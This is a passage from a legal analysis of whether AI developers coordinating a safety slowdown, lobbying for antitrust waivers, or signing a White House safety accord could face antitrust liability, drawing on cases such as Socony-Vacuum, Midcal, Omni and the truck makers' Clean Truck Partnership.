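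The timing also has an innocent explanation. The companies were watching the same rapid progress and had all just seen the same security incident, and executives often respond quickly when a rival publishes something important. In *Bell Atlantic Corp. v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that parallel behaviour and a bare claim of conspiracy are not enough to start an antitrust case. The plaintiff must allege facts that suggest an actual agreement. The plaintiffs there accused local telephone companies of staying out of each other's territories, and quoted a chief executive who had told a newspaper that entering a neighbour's market would not be right. The Court noted that he had reportedly also said he thought such a business could not sustain itself.

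A judge who read Altman's reply in the same way would find support for both sides. Altman welcomed a "federal framework that sets consistent safety requirements", which is advocacy. He added that OpenAI did not think it had to wait for an exemption or a law "to begin the work of providing this confidence". The subscribers can argue that he was accepting Amodei's plan without the government support Amodei had thought necessary. But Altman did not say in that sentence that OpenAI would delay a model, or that it would do so only if the others did. The work could be safety testing that OpenAI does alone.

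The subscribers' claim that the companies made an agreement looks weak based on the public statements alone. It would be much stronger with evidence that the companies had exchanged release dates, settled on a common limit on computing power, or delayed models that were ready to sell. Plaintiffs usually get internal messages only after a judge lets the case proceed, so a complaint that relies on public remarks may fail before anyone finds out whether such evidence exists.

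The subscribers must also show a loss. A customer who pays the same price for a worse product can suffer a real antitrust injury and, unlike an excluded rival, need not show exclusion from a market. But the subscribers would have to show that the models they paid for would have been better or cheaper without the agreement. The companies might quote Amodei, who wrote in November that "everything is happening faster", as evidence that nothing had slowed down. The subscribers could reply that progress would have been faster still, though they would need an expert to estimate by how much. For an injunction they would need to prove only a threatened loss, which may suit their case better because they sued so soon after the statements.

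The FTC would not have to prove an agreement. The FTC Act, under which it brought *Trial Lawyers*, also prohibits unfair methods of competition that fall short of a conspiracy. In 2006 the agency settled with Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, after accusing it of using an investor call to invite its only rival to end a price war. Nobody alleged that the rival had accepted. An essay on AI safety that asks governments to act is much closer to political speech than a remark about coupon prices, so the FTC would have a harder case against Amodei. Private plaintiffs cannot sue under the FTC Act.

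### How lobbying can become evidence

Even if the companies' requests to government are immune, the subscribers may be able to use them as evidence of purpose under *Pennington*. In that case, Justice White relied on an older rule that conduct nobody can sue over may still help show the purpose and character of the conduct being challenged.

The rule works best when a plaintiff already has proof of a private agreement. Suppose three developers promised each other by email not to train models above a certain size, and they say safety was their only reason. One of them had told a senator's staff that a size limit would stop a competitor from catching up. The plaintiff cannot recover damages for that conversation or for a law that results from it. But the jury might hear about the conversation because it helps explain why the developers made the promise, and the judge could tell jurors to consider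 it only for that purpose.

Evidence of lobbying is much less useful for proving that an agreement exists. Companies that petition together have to meet, exchange drafts and settle on a common position, so evidence of these activities is as consistent with lawful lobbying as with a conspiracy. If a court let a jury infer a secret agreement from the meetings alone, companies would risk antitrust liability by lobbying together, even though joint lobbying is immune. But if an executive told a congressional committee that the companies had already agreed to hold back their next models, a plaintiff could presumably use that statement to prove the agreement, whatever the executive was asking Congress to do.

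Amodei's request for an antitrust waiver could help either side. The subscribers can argue that he knew his plan was illegal without one. Anthropic can argue that people usually ask for permission before they act. Anthropic's reading seems to fit the essay better, because Amodei presented coordination as a later step. It would be less convincing if the companies had started to coordinate before asking for the waiver, and Altman's remark about not waiting is a problem for Anthropic for the same reason.

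More trouble may come from Amodei's statement that coordinated pacing would let developers do vital safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He was probably explaining why a company cannot easily slow down alone. But the protection he described comes from knowing that competitors will slow down too, and section 1 of the Sherman Act is meant to stop companies from arranging that.

### Could a coordinated slowdown be lawful?

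Without immunity, the companies would have to defend a real slowdown agreement under ordinary antitrust law. Three months before the lawsuit, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) examined how such a defence might go. It starts from a plan by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which evaluators test models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and tells the other developers, who stop work on similar models. Work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

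Felstead considers three versions. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, perhaps under public pressure, the antitrust risk is low because there is no agreement. But he doubts this would achieve much, since a company that pauses alone mainly changes who is in the lead. If the companies sign a formal agreement, a court could treat it as an output restriction and apply the per se rule. In the intermediate version, each company makes a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. Felstead finds this more defensible, but one company's failed test would still reduce another company's output, so the separate contracts might work like a single agreement.

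Companies will trust a pause only if it includes firm commitments, a duty to notify the others, outside verification and a penalty for cheating. Felstead points out that these features would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists and what its terms are. Vagueness may protect the four companies in court, but it would also make their slowdown ineffective.

The companies would first try to avoid the per se rule. Felstead quotes the Supreme Court as saying in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) that output limits are "ordinarily" illegal per se. But the Court applied the rule of reason in that case, because college teams must agree on some things to have a sport to sell, and still held that the limits on televised games were illegal. AI developers do not need each other's agreement to sell a model, so they would find it harder to claim the same treatment. They might do better with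 a common test that each model must pass before release, which resembles the safety standards that courts usually judge under the rule of reason. A promise to limit how much models improve each year has no obvious connection to whether a particular model is safe.

Under the rule of reason, the companies would still need to show a benefit that antitrust law recognises. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks courts are unlikely to accept that competition itself is too dangerous for one industry. He allows that they might be more lenient with a monitored pause triggered by a failed test, because the possible harm is catastrophic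 and would fall mostly on people who never bought anything from the companies.

The engineers' case does not rule out every safety argument. The engineers wanted to stop customers from making any price comparisons, and could not connect a particular low bid to an unsafe bridge. A pause only on models that have failed a published test is narrower, and the companies could point to the test result. But they would have to explain why one company's failed test should stop another company's work, and why the pause should last longer than it takes to fix the fault.

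Antitrust law also protects competition to develop products that nobody sells yet. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the largest American carmakers and their trade association for agreeing not to compete in developing and installing pollution controls. The case settled that year. A judge may well have more sympathy for AI developers, who would be holding back capabilities they consider risky, than for carmakers accused of holding back a safety improvement. But both are agreements to slow development, which may delay a cheaper or better product.

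A company's lawyers may care less about the chance of eventually winning a lawsuit than about the cost of fighting it. Felstead mentions years of litigation, treble damages, copycat class actions and state attorneys general who are not bound by federal decisions about whom to sue. He wrote before the subscribers sued, and their case supports his point because they needed only an essay and some approving replies to start it.

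In November, Amodei described an approach that carries less antitrust risk. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had taken its first steps towards these rules "voluntarily and unilaterally". Proposing the law is petitioning, and a company that follows its own proposal has not agreed with anyone. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported that by early December OpenAI also wanted to pace. OpenAI can copy Anthropic's steps, and Anthropic can hope that it will, without an agreement between them. The risk returns if either company makes its restraint depend on a promise from the other.

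### A waiver, new guidance or neither

Amodei's request in his first essay was fairly limited. He thought it would help if the US government mediated conversations between AI companies "or at least" enabled them, and he wanted a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". A conversation does not restrain trade by itself, although exchanging competitive plans can be illegal under the rule of reason and can help prove an agreement. A waiver limited to talks would let engineers compare test results with less fear of a lawsuit, but it would not obviously permit the limits on progress that he proposed as the outcome.

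The companies later seem to have asked for more. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that they approached Congress and federal regulators about a "broad exemption" that would allow a coordinated slowdown. These requests are immune, but the immunity does not let the companies act as if they already had the exemption.

The effect of a waiver depends on who grants it. If the Justice Department and the FTC promised not to sue over a slowdown, subscribers and state attorneys general still could. The promise might help persuade a judge that the agreement was reasonable, but it would not change the Sherman Act. Only Congress can take away the right to sue for treble damages, so an agency waiver of the kind Amodei described would not have stopped the September lawsuit.

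The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives some joint research partial antitrust protection. Courts must judge qualifying ventures by the rule of reason, and a venture that notifies the agencies faces only actual damages, not treble damages. Developers could probably use the Act for a joint laboratory that studies how to detect deception in models. It is much less useful for a slowdown, because it generally excludes agreements that restrict what members sell or what other research they do. Congress extended similar protection to standard-setting bodies in 2004, but not to the companies that take part in them.

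Critics of a new antitrust exemption disagree about what is wrong with it. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a "ruse" and suggest ways to organise safety talks until the federal government takes charge. FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson doubted that companies could sincerely want more safety regulation while seeking exemptions to agree on limits among themselves, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The two requests are compatible if the exemption lasts only until a law passes. But a company that already has permission to set limits with its rivals has less reason to want a regulator to set them, so Ferguson has some grounds for suspicion.

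Others think the companies already have enough legal room to cooperate. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues that several existing routes offer different degrees of protection and oversight, and that people debating a waiver understate how much these routes allow. Miller is writing about collective safety work in general, most of which is less risky than a slowdown. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a group of experts in November the harder question of how the law should treat competitors who agree that safety requires a slower rollout. One of the two positions it offered them was that no exemption is needed, because existing antitrust principles are already enough to identify genuine, narrowly tailored cooperation.

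In December 2024 the agencies withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and on 23 February 2026 they opened a joint public inquiry into new ones. Felstead had suggested in Lawfare that the agencies could commit to analysing good-faith safety research under the rule of reason, and he later reported that several respondents had asked for some protection for AI safety work. He now wants the guidelines to explain when the rule of reason would also apply to a pause. The Chamber's experts were still discussing the need for guidance in mid-November, so the inquiry had apparently not settled the matter.

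Guidelines that favour collaboration might not help with a slowdown. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, told the agencies that cooperation between technology companies can benefit competition, especially in AI, and proposed that they ask whether a collaboration is likely to restrict output, coordinate prices, exclude competitors or suppress innovation. Joint research on safety tests would usually do none of these things. An agreement to develop more capable models more slowly would deliberately restrict output and suppress innovation, and its members would have to convince the agencies that the extra time was worth it. Felstead thinks a statute would be the cleanest solution. If Congress required developers to stop when a model crossed a defined threshold, they would be obeying the law and would not need an agreement with each other, though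 he considers this the least likely outcome in the near term.

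## What if the government itself asks for the agreement?

Companies that coordinate because an official asked them to are in a weaker legal position than companies that obey a law. Petitioning immunity does not cover an agreement between competitors, even if the government requested it. The companies need a statute, or a state policy that meets strict tests, to protect the agreement. This became a practical problem for AI companies on 29 September 2026, when six of them signed a joint safety commitment with President Donald Trump.

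### The oil companies' "dancing partners"

In the early 1930s, a glut of oil from East Texas pushed down the price of petrol in the American Midwest. Small refiners had little storage, so they sold their surplus at whatever price they could get, which lowered the spot price on which many dealers' contracts depended. In 1935 the major oil companies, which sold more than four-fifths of the region's petrol, began a joint buying programme. Each chose one or more small refiners as its "dancing partners" and bought their surplus every month. This took the cheapest petrol off the market and the spot price rose, though the companies did not set a price.

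The oil companies had some reason to think Washington approved. Under the National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933, industries wrote codes of fair competition. Interior Secretary Harold Ickes, who administered the oil industry's code, had asked a Socony-Vacuum executive to organise committees to stop price wars. Federal officials also knew about the companies' buying.

In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), the Supreme Court restored the criminal convictions of twelve companies and five individuals by 5 votes to 2. Justice Douglas, who later wrote *California Motor Transport*, held that the companies would have had no immunity even if officials had "winked at" their buying programme. Congress had provided an exemption only for conduct formally approved under the National Industrial Recovery Act, and the companies had not obtained that approval. If informal approval were enough,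 Douglas wrote, "virtual volunteers" would be making national policy. He added that nothing officials knew or approved before the Act ended in mid-1935 could excuse the buying that continued afterwards.

The companies could not argue that their programme served the Act's aims either, because the Court applied the per se rule. Under the rule of reason, an official request might help a little as evidence that competitors had a public purpose. A criminal defendant may also have a defence if an official with the right authority assured it that its conduct was legal. But an official who says AI companies ought to work together on safety has not assured them that any particular agreement is legal.

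### What a state must do to replace competition

A state can protect private companies from antitrust liability in a way that a federal official acting without a statute cannot. Under *Parker*, the Sherman Act does not restrict what a state does as sovereign. The companies' protection is less certain when the state leaves the important decision to them.

California once required wine producers to file their resale prices with the state, and no wholesaler could charge less. The state accused a wholesaler, Midcal Aluminum, of selling 27 cases of wine below the Gallo winery's scheduled prices. In *California Retail Liquor Dealers Association v. Midcal Aluminum* (1980), the Supreme Court held that such a scheme escapes antitrust law only if the state has clearly expressed a policy of replacing competition and itself actively supervises the result.

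California passed the policy test, since its legislature plainly meant to permit resale price-setting. But it failed the supervision test because officials enforced whatever prices the producers chose without checking whether they were reasonable or monitoring the market. Justice Lewis Powell called this a "gauzy cloak of state involvement" over private price fixing.

In *FTC v. Ticor Title Insurance Co.* (1992), the Court explained how much supervision it expects. Title insurers had set fees jointly and filed them with state regulators, and the fees took effect unless the regulators objected. At most, the regulators checked the arithmetic. One regulator asked for more information and received it seven years later, and the fees stayed in force in the meantime. The Court held that a power to object does not count as supervision if nobody uses it.

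Even an official state body may need a supervisor. North Carolina's dental board was a state agency, but six of its eight members were practising dentists elected by other dentists. When non-dentists began offering cheaper teeth whitening, the board sent at least 47 official letters telling them and their suppliers to stop. The state's dental law did not mention whitening, and most of the dentists then on the board earned money from providing it.

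In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Court ruled 6–3 that the board had no immunity. A board with a controlling number of decision-makers who are active in the market it regulates is immune only if the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must review the substance of a decision, not just the procedure, and must have the power to veto or change it. The supervisor also may not compete in the market. The board did not claim that anyone had supervised its campaign against teeth whitening.

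Justice Samuel Alito argued in dissent that the case should have ended because the board was a state agency. He also complained that the majority had not defined "controlling number". FTC staff later advised states that the number need not be a majority. A determined minority can control a board if the other members rarely attend or defer to its expertise, which could matter for AI because few people outside the large developers have worked on the most capable models.

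### Applying the tests to AI laws

A statute that binds each developer directly raises the fewest problems. When a legislature sets a deadline for reporting serious incidents, each company is obeying the state, so there is no agreement that could violate section 1. The Supreme Court reached that conclusion about rent control in *Fisher v. City of Berkeley* (1986), where landlords kept to the same rent ceiling because the city had imposed it on them. The protection covers only what the law requires. If the law gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, the protection does not cover an agreement among them that none will report sooner.

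A state that lets a private body decide who complies has to do more. Suppose a state bans the release of any frontier model without a certificate from the Standards Authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning. The law would probably pass the policy test, because a legislature that requires a certificate must expect some models to be refused one. The supervision test would require an official who has the power to examine the reasons for a refusal and overturn it, and who uses that power in practice. A court would probably treat a right to complain to an office with no technical staff like the unused powers in *Ticor*.

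The state could instead give the decision to its own employees. New York has moved toward this by letting an office in its Department of Financial Services write rules. If the office also set up a board to approve testing methods and filled most of the board's seats with developers' employees, *North Carolina Dental* would apply to the board despite its official title.

In Illinois, public officials, not the auditors, decide whether a developer broke the law, but this gives little protection to what companies do before that decision. For example, if the large developers agreed to hire only auditors who use the developers' preferred tests, an excluded auditor could challenge the restriction because no state official would have chosen it.

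State supervision is weakest where a law leaves the content of a rule to industry consensus. California's law on safety frameworks resembles the wine scheme, since the state enforces rules whose substance no official has approved. This is harmless as long as developers write their frameworks independently. But if they privately agreed on the same danger threshold, the state would punish any developer that departed from it, even though no official had considered whether the threshold was sensible. State enforcement would make the agreement more stable, which is a reason for a court to examine it more closely.

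A shared safety threshold could still be legal. The wine producers were setting prices, whereas courts would normally judge a safety threshold under the rule of reason, and the developers would have to defend it themselves.

### Four carmakers and California

The federal government has already investigated competitors for making an environmental deal with a state. In July 2019, Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen announced a deal with the California Air Resources Board, the state's air-pollution regulator. The companies agreed to cut greenhouse gas emissions from new cars nationwide by about 3.7% a year for model years 2022 to 2026. At the time, the Trump administration was proposing to freeze the federal standards at their 2020 level.

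The Justice Department's Antitrust Division wrote to the four companies in August to ask whether they had broken the law by agreeing with each other. In early September, lawyers for the federal environment and transport departments separately told California that the deal appeared to conflict with federal law. The antitrust inquiry ended in February 2020 without charges.

That June, John Elias, a career official in the division, told the House Judiciary Committee that the division's political leaders had ordered the inquiry the day after Trump attacked the deal on Twitter. Makan Delrahim, the head of the division, had rejected claims of political influence and argued that a good purpose does not excuse collusion. Whatever prompted the letters, Delrahim was right about the law. The companies would not have gained immunity because they wanted cleaner air or a single national standard.

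They still had good defences. Each could say that it had bargained with California for its own reasons and would have accepted the same terms whatever the others did. They had also promised to improve their cars, whereas the Justice Department accused the carmakers in the 1969 case of holding back pollution controls. State-action immunity would have been a less reliable defence, because California had not imposed the terms by regulation and it is doubtful that one state can authorise a restraint on cars sold in the other 49.

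In August 2020 the four companies and Volvo each signed a separate contract with the regulator. Separate contracts do not rule out an agreement between the companies, as Felstead pointed out about AI auditors, but they let each company show what it promised and to whom. No court ruled on the deal, so the inquiry is a precedent only for what enforcers may do. It shows that a state's support does not stop a hostile federal administration from investigating.

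### A promise to follow the rules even if they fell

The truck makers took a larger risk. In July 2023, ten manufacturers and their trade association, the Truck and Engine Manufacturers Association, signed the Clean Truck Partnership with the same California regulator. The manufacturers included Daimler Truck, Volvo, Paccar and Navistar (now International Motors). California agreed to bring its nitrogen oxide rules closer to the federal ones from 2027 and to give manufacturers at least four years' notice of new requirements. In return, the companies promised to meet the state's truck rules, including the requirement to sell a rising share of zero-emission vehicles.

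They promised to do this whatever the outcome of any lawsuit over California's authority to make the rules. This promise was the most valuable part of the deal for the regulator, because California needs a federal waiver to set its own vehicle standards and opponents were likely to challenge the waiver in court. It was also the riskiest part for the companies. While a valid rule is in force, a manufacturer that sells fewer diesel trucks can say that the law requires it. If a court strikes down the rule and the manufacturer still limits its diesel sales, it is bound only by an agreement it signed alongside its competitors.

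Suppose a haulage firm pays $10,000 more for a diesel truck because manufacturers are rationing them. If the rationing results from a valid state rule, *Noerr* and *Pennington* are an obstacle to a claim for the $10,000, even if the manufacturers lobbied for the rule. If the rule is no longer in force and the manufacturers keep to their limits because they promised to, the firm can argue that the extra cost results from a private agreement to restrict output. It would still have to show that the manufacturers committed to each other and not only to California. A single document signed by all of them and their trade association would help.

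Nebraska used this feature against them. In November 2024 its Attorney General, Mike Hilgers, sued the four largest makers of heavy trucks and the association in state court, alleging that they had conspired to reduce the supply of diesel trucks. The companies could reasonably answer that the rules were still in force and that a manufacturer might want certainty and longer notice for itself. But their promise to continue even without the rules made it harder to argue that they were merely obeying the law.

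In June 2025, Trump signed resolutions of Congress that cancelled the federal waivers for California's truck standards. California still expected the manufacturers to keep their promise, while the federal government wanted them to drop it. On 11 August, Daimler, International, Paccar and Volvo sued the Californian regulator to get out of the deal.

The next day the FTC announced that it had closed an investigation of the four companies and the association. They had told the agency that they regarded the partnership as unenforceable, and they promised not to make similar deals. The FTC filed no complaint, so it never had to prove that the partnership was illegal or answer a defence based on state-action immunity. California considered the partnership enforceable and sued the four companies in October for breaking it. A federal judge in Sacramento then temporarily barred the state from enforcing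 the partnership.

The manufacturers would have been safer if each had promised to obey the rules only for as long as they were valid. That would have given California much less, because valid rules bind companies anyway. An AI regulator that wants protection against a future lawsuit or a change of government may also ask developers to promise to follow its rules even if they stop being valid. Developers who agreed would give up their best explanation for acting alike, which is that the law required it.

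### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The federal government's agreement with AI companies contains a similar promise. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. The White House now lists Musk's company as SpaceX. Amazon and Microsoft, which belong to the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign.

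The document's own title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes most of its four "layers of controls and audits":

- Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. It also makes sure that they do not hack into systems or enter them in unintended ways.
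- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
- An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the work and receives the reports.

These promises should worry an antitrust lawyer much less than the truck makers' did. They concern how a company supervises itself and do not limit how many models it may sell, what it may charge or how quickly it may improve them. The signatories declared that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", which suggests six parallel duties rather than a joint plan. A customer would have trouble showing that an internal safety team had raised prices. Companies could pass the cost of an audit on to customers, but a court applying the rule of reason would weigh that against a fairly obvious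 benefit.

Two other passages carry more risk. In one, the companies agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices as models become more capable. In the other, Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reports, they acknowledged that governments might one day turn the controls into law but committed to them "regardless of whether this is required of companies". As with the truck makers, the commitment does not depend on a law, so anyone it harms can attribute the harm to the companies' agreement rather than to the government. The AI companies committed to different actions than the truck makers did, but if they later use their meetings to add a waiting period before each release, the Accord will look much more like the Clean Truck Partnership.

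### Who writes the minimum standards?

The Accord originally had no deadlines. The Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force responsible for it, adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force also told AI companies to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility". On 3 December its members met the six companies and agreed on dates.

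By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance. The pledges remain voluntary and the auditors have no deadline to finish their work, as Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

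The White House's statement doesn't specify who will write the minimum standards. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, quotes it as saying that the signatories committed to having "minimum internal standards for internal controls". The word "internal" suggests that each company will write its own. If so, the six have agreed to have standards but not on their content, and the antitrust risk is low.

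The companies could also write a common minimum standard at the regular meetings they promised to hold. That would be a private standard, so under *Allied Tube* they would have no immunity for any harm it did in the marketplace. Smaller companies were already unhappy in August, when the administration met with large companies and then did not publish a set of AI rules, according to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*. If the new standard were also secret, a newcomer would find it hard to meet, and the signatories would struggle to argue that the secrecy helped customers.

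If the task force wrote the minimum itself, officials would have made the decision, and the companies' suggestions to them would be petitioning. But a voluntary standard would still not have the force of law. If the six companies promised each other to follow it, a court would examine that promise, much as Douglas examined the oil companies' buying programme even though officials had encouraged them to stop price wars.

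### Does the Accord protect anyone from an antitrust suit?

The Accord's published terms include no antitrust exemption, although the companies had been asking the government for one, and a president's signature could not have created one. Mascellino reported that the Accord creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump told reporters it was "morally binding". Vice President JD Vance presented this as a choice, praising the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. That choice leaves the companies with a much weaker defence than an actual regulation would have given them.

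Courts sometimes hold that federal regulation displaces antitrust law even when Congress has not said so. In *Credit Suisse Securities v. Billing* (2007), the Supreme Court dismissed antitrust claims against banks that had jointly sold new shares, because the Securities and Exchange Commission had authority over the practices and was using it. The Accord gives no agency comparable authority.

In practice, the Accord makes a federal lawsuit less likely for now. FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson is a vice-chair of the task force and attended the December meeting, according to Stan. He would find it awkward to sue over a commitment he helped schedule. But the subscribers who sued in September don't need his permission, and neither do state attorneys general. Private plaintiffs generally have four years to claim damages, and federal prosecutors have five to bring charges, so an administration that takes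 office in 2029 could still investigate the companies' 2026 agreement. The FTC closed its case on the truck makers' deal only two years after they signed it with a friendly regulator.

Congress has created a safer procedure for some emergencies. Under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, the president can authorise officials to organise voluntary agreements between companies when there is a threat to national defence. The Attorney General must first find that no option less harmful to competition would reasonably achieve the agreement's purpose. Companies that follow the agreement and the Act's procedural rules have a defence against antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this procedure in 2020 to let competitors coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the COVID-19 pandemic.

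AI companies could plausibly seek such an agreement to share information about models that attack critical infrastructure, since the Act's definition of national defence includes protecting that infrastructure. A general slowdown would be harder to justify, because the Attorney General would have to explain why separate limits on each company, or tests of individual models, would not be enough. The Accord's signatories have not gone through this procedure. Like the oil companies in 1935, they have official encouragement but not the approval that Congress required for the exemption.

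## When do sham lobbying and false safety claims lose protection?

A company loses petitioning immunity under the sham exception if it does not want what it asks the government for and uses the request itself to hurt a competitor. In some courts, it can also lose immunity by lying to officials, even if it wants the result. Suppose an AI developer files a hopeless objection to a rival's data centre because the six-month hearing will delay the project. The objection is a sham even if every sentence in it is true. If the developer instead invents test results to get a strict safety rule, its request is not a sham, because it wants the rule, but its immunity depends on how the court treats the lie.

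Courts apply the sham exception narrowly, and lobbying almost never falls within it. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether lies told to agencies lose protection, and in October 2025 the Supreme Court declined to resolve the disagreement.

### Billboards and the mayor's friends

The modern definition of a sham comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *City of Columbia v. Omni Outdoor Advertising, Inc.* (1991), a dispute about billboards in South Carolina. Columbia Outdoor Advertising controlled more than 95% of the local market. The mayor and other council members were friends of its majority owner, and the company sometimes gave their campaigns money and free billboard space. When a Georgia company, Omni, began putting up billboards in 1981, Columbia Outdoor's executives asked city officials for zoning rules restricting new billboards. Some residents and newspaper writers wanted restrictions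 too.

The council first stopped most billboard construction for 180 days, but a state court struck the ordinance down. In September 1982 the council limited the size, location and spacing of billboards. Columbia Outdoor already had its signs in place, so the limits mainly hurt Omni. A jury found that the city and Columbia Outdoor had conspired, and awarded Omni $600,000 on one antitrust claim and $400,000 on another, before trebling. The trial judge set the verdict aside, but an appeals court restored it, partly because it thought the jury could have found the lobbying a sham.

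The Supreme Court reversed that decision 6–3. Justice Antonin Scalia explained that lobbying is a sham when a company uses the government's process itself, rather than the outcome, to harm a competitor. He gave the standard example of a company that files frivolous objections to a competitor's licence application only to impose expense and delay, without expecting officials to refuse the licence. Columbia Outdoor, by contrast, wanted the ordinances, and its lobbying would have done Omni little harm if the council had rejected them.

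Omni also complained that Columbia Outdoor had tried to delay Omni's entry into the market and deny it a fair hearing. Scalia answered that a wish to delay a competitor does not make lobbying a sham if the delay would come from the law being sought. He added that any lobbyist tries "to get his opponent ignored". Denying a competitor a hearing might be improper, and other laws might punish it, but he did not want judges to use the Sherman Act to supervise politics.

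The Court also refused to create an exception for officials who conspire with the company that lobbies them. Lawmakers who pass a bill have nearly always agreed with somebody to do so, and Scalia thought it desirable that they often do what citizens ask. He rejected limiting the exception to corrupt decisions, or to decisions against the public interest, because most regulation helps some people and hurts others, so either test would let a jury second-guess almost any regulation. He also rejected a test based on bribery, though it would be easier to apply, because a mayor can take a bribe for something he should have done anyway, and Congress has passed separate laws against bribery.

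Justice John Paul Stevens dissented because he thought the Sherman Act should cover deals in which officials use the zoning power to give one company exclusive privileges. He trusted juries to distinguish a city's independent decision from one made solely to carry out a private bargain. Scalia replied that most cases fall between those extremes, and doubted that even the wisest judge could sort them. Under Scalia's view, an AI company keeps its immunity even if its bill's sponsor has taken the company's campaign money and promised in advance to vote for the bill.

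Columbia Outdoor had not necessarily won the whole case. Omni had also accused it of spreading malicious rumours, charging artificially low prices and persuading Omni's customers to break their contracts. None of these acts was petitioning, and the Supreme Court sent the case back for the lower court to consider them.

### Why a request that succeeds is rarely a sham

In *Professional Real Estate Investors, Inc. v. Columbia Pictures Industries, Inc.* (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court set out a test for when a lawsuit is a sham. A resort hotel rented films on videodisc to its guests and hoped to sell disc players to other hotels. It competed with Columbia Pictures, which licensed films to hotels through a cable system. Columbia and seven other studios sued the hotel for copyright infringement in 1983 and lost. The hotel claimed that the lawsuit was a sham meant to suppress a competitor.

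Justice Clarence Thomas held that a plaintiff must prove two things to show that a lawsuit is a sham. First, the lawsuit must be "objectively baseless", meaning that no reasonable litigant could realistically expect to win it. A court may consider motive only if the lawsuit is baseless, and it then asks whether the lawsuit concealed an attempt to hurt a competitor through the legal process itself. The company that sued can easily pass the objective part of the test, because it needs only a reasonable belief that a court might uphold its claim. The studios had that because courts in other parts of the country had ruled for copyright owners in similar disputes about video rentals.

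The order of the two steps can keep a plaintiff from getting evidence of motive. The hotel asked for evidence about why the studios sued, and the courts refused because the lawsuit was reasonable on its face. A plaintiff may therefore never see an email in which an executive says a lawsuit is meant to exhaust a smaller rival.

Thomas added in a footnote that a winning lawsuit is by definition not a sham, and that a losing one may still have been reasonable. Stevens agreed with the result but thought the majority had gone too far. He imagined a company that has some chance of winning a lawsuit, but would find it too expensive to bring if it didn't also hurt a competitor. He would have let courts call such a suit a sham, but the majority's wording seems to protect it. This is a serious gap, because a company with a large legal budget can usually find a claim that is not quite hopeless.

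Successful lobbying is hard to call a sham for a similar reason. Passing the requested law shows that the request was realistic, and the company normally relies on the law, not the hearings, to hurt its rival. Unsuccessful lobbying is also hard to attack. A judge can decide whether a lawsuit had a legal basis, but it makes little sense to ask whether a request for a bill was baseless, because a legislature may pass almost any bill. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, has therefore held that the test for baselessness applies to lobbying executive officials only when they must follow enforceable standards that are subject to review.

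The sham exception could still apply to unusual lobbying. Suppose a developer asks a state agency to ban a rival's model, tells the rival's largest customer about the request, and drops it as soon as the customer switches. A message showing that the developer never cared whether the agency agreed would be strong evidence of a sham. Without such evidence, a court would probably treat the request as genuine but abandoned.

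### Four hotels or twenty-nine lawsuits?

*California Motor Transport* involved a different kind of alleged abuse, blanket objections to rivals' applications. A company that files enough objections will probably win a few by luck. If one win proved the whole campaign genuine, the sham exception would be useless against such campaigns.

In *USS-POSCO* (1994), the Ninth Circuit created a separate test for a series of filings. Unions had allegedly brought 29 legal actions against a non-union builder. The court asked whether the unions had a policy of starting proceedings without regard to merit, in order to injure the builder. Under this test, a judge considers the filer's purpose at the time, not only whether each claim had some basis in hindsight. The unions kept their immunity because they had won 15 of the 29 actions, which hardly suggested that they had filed without regard to merit.

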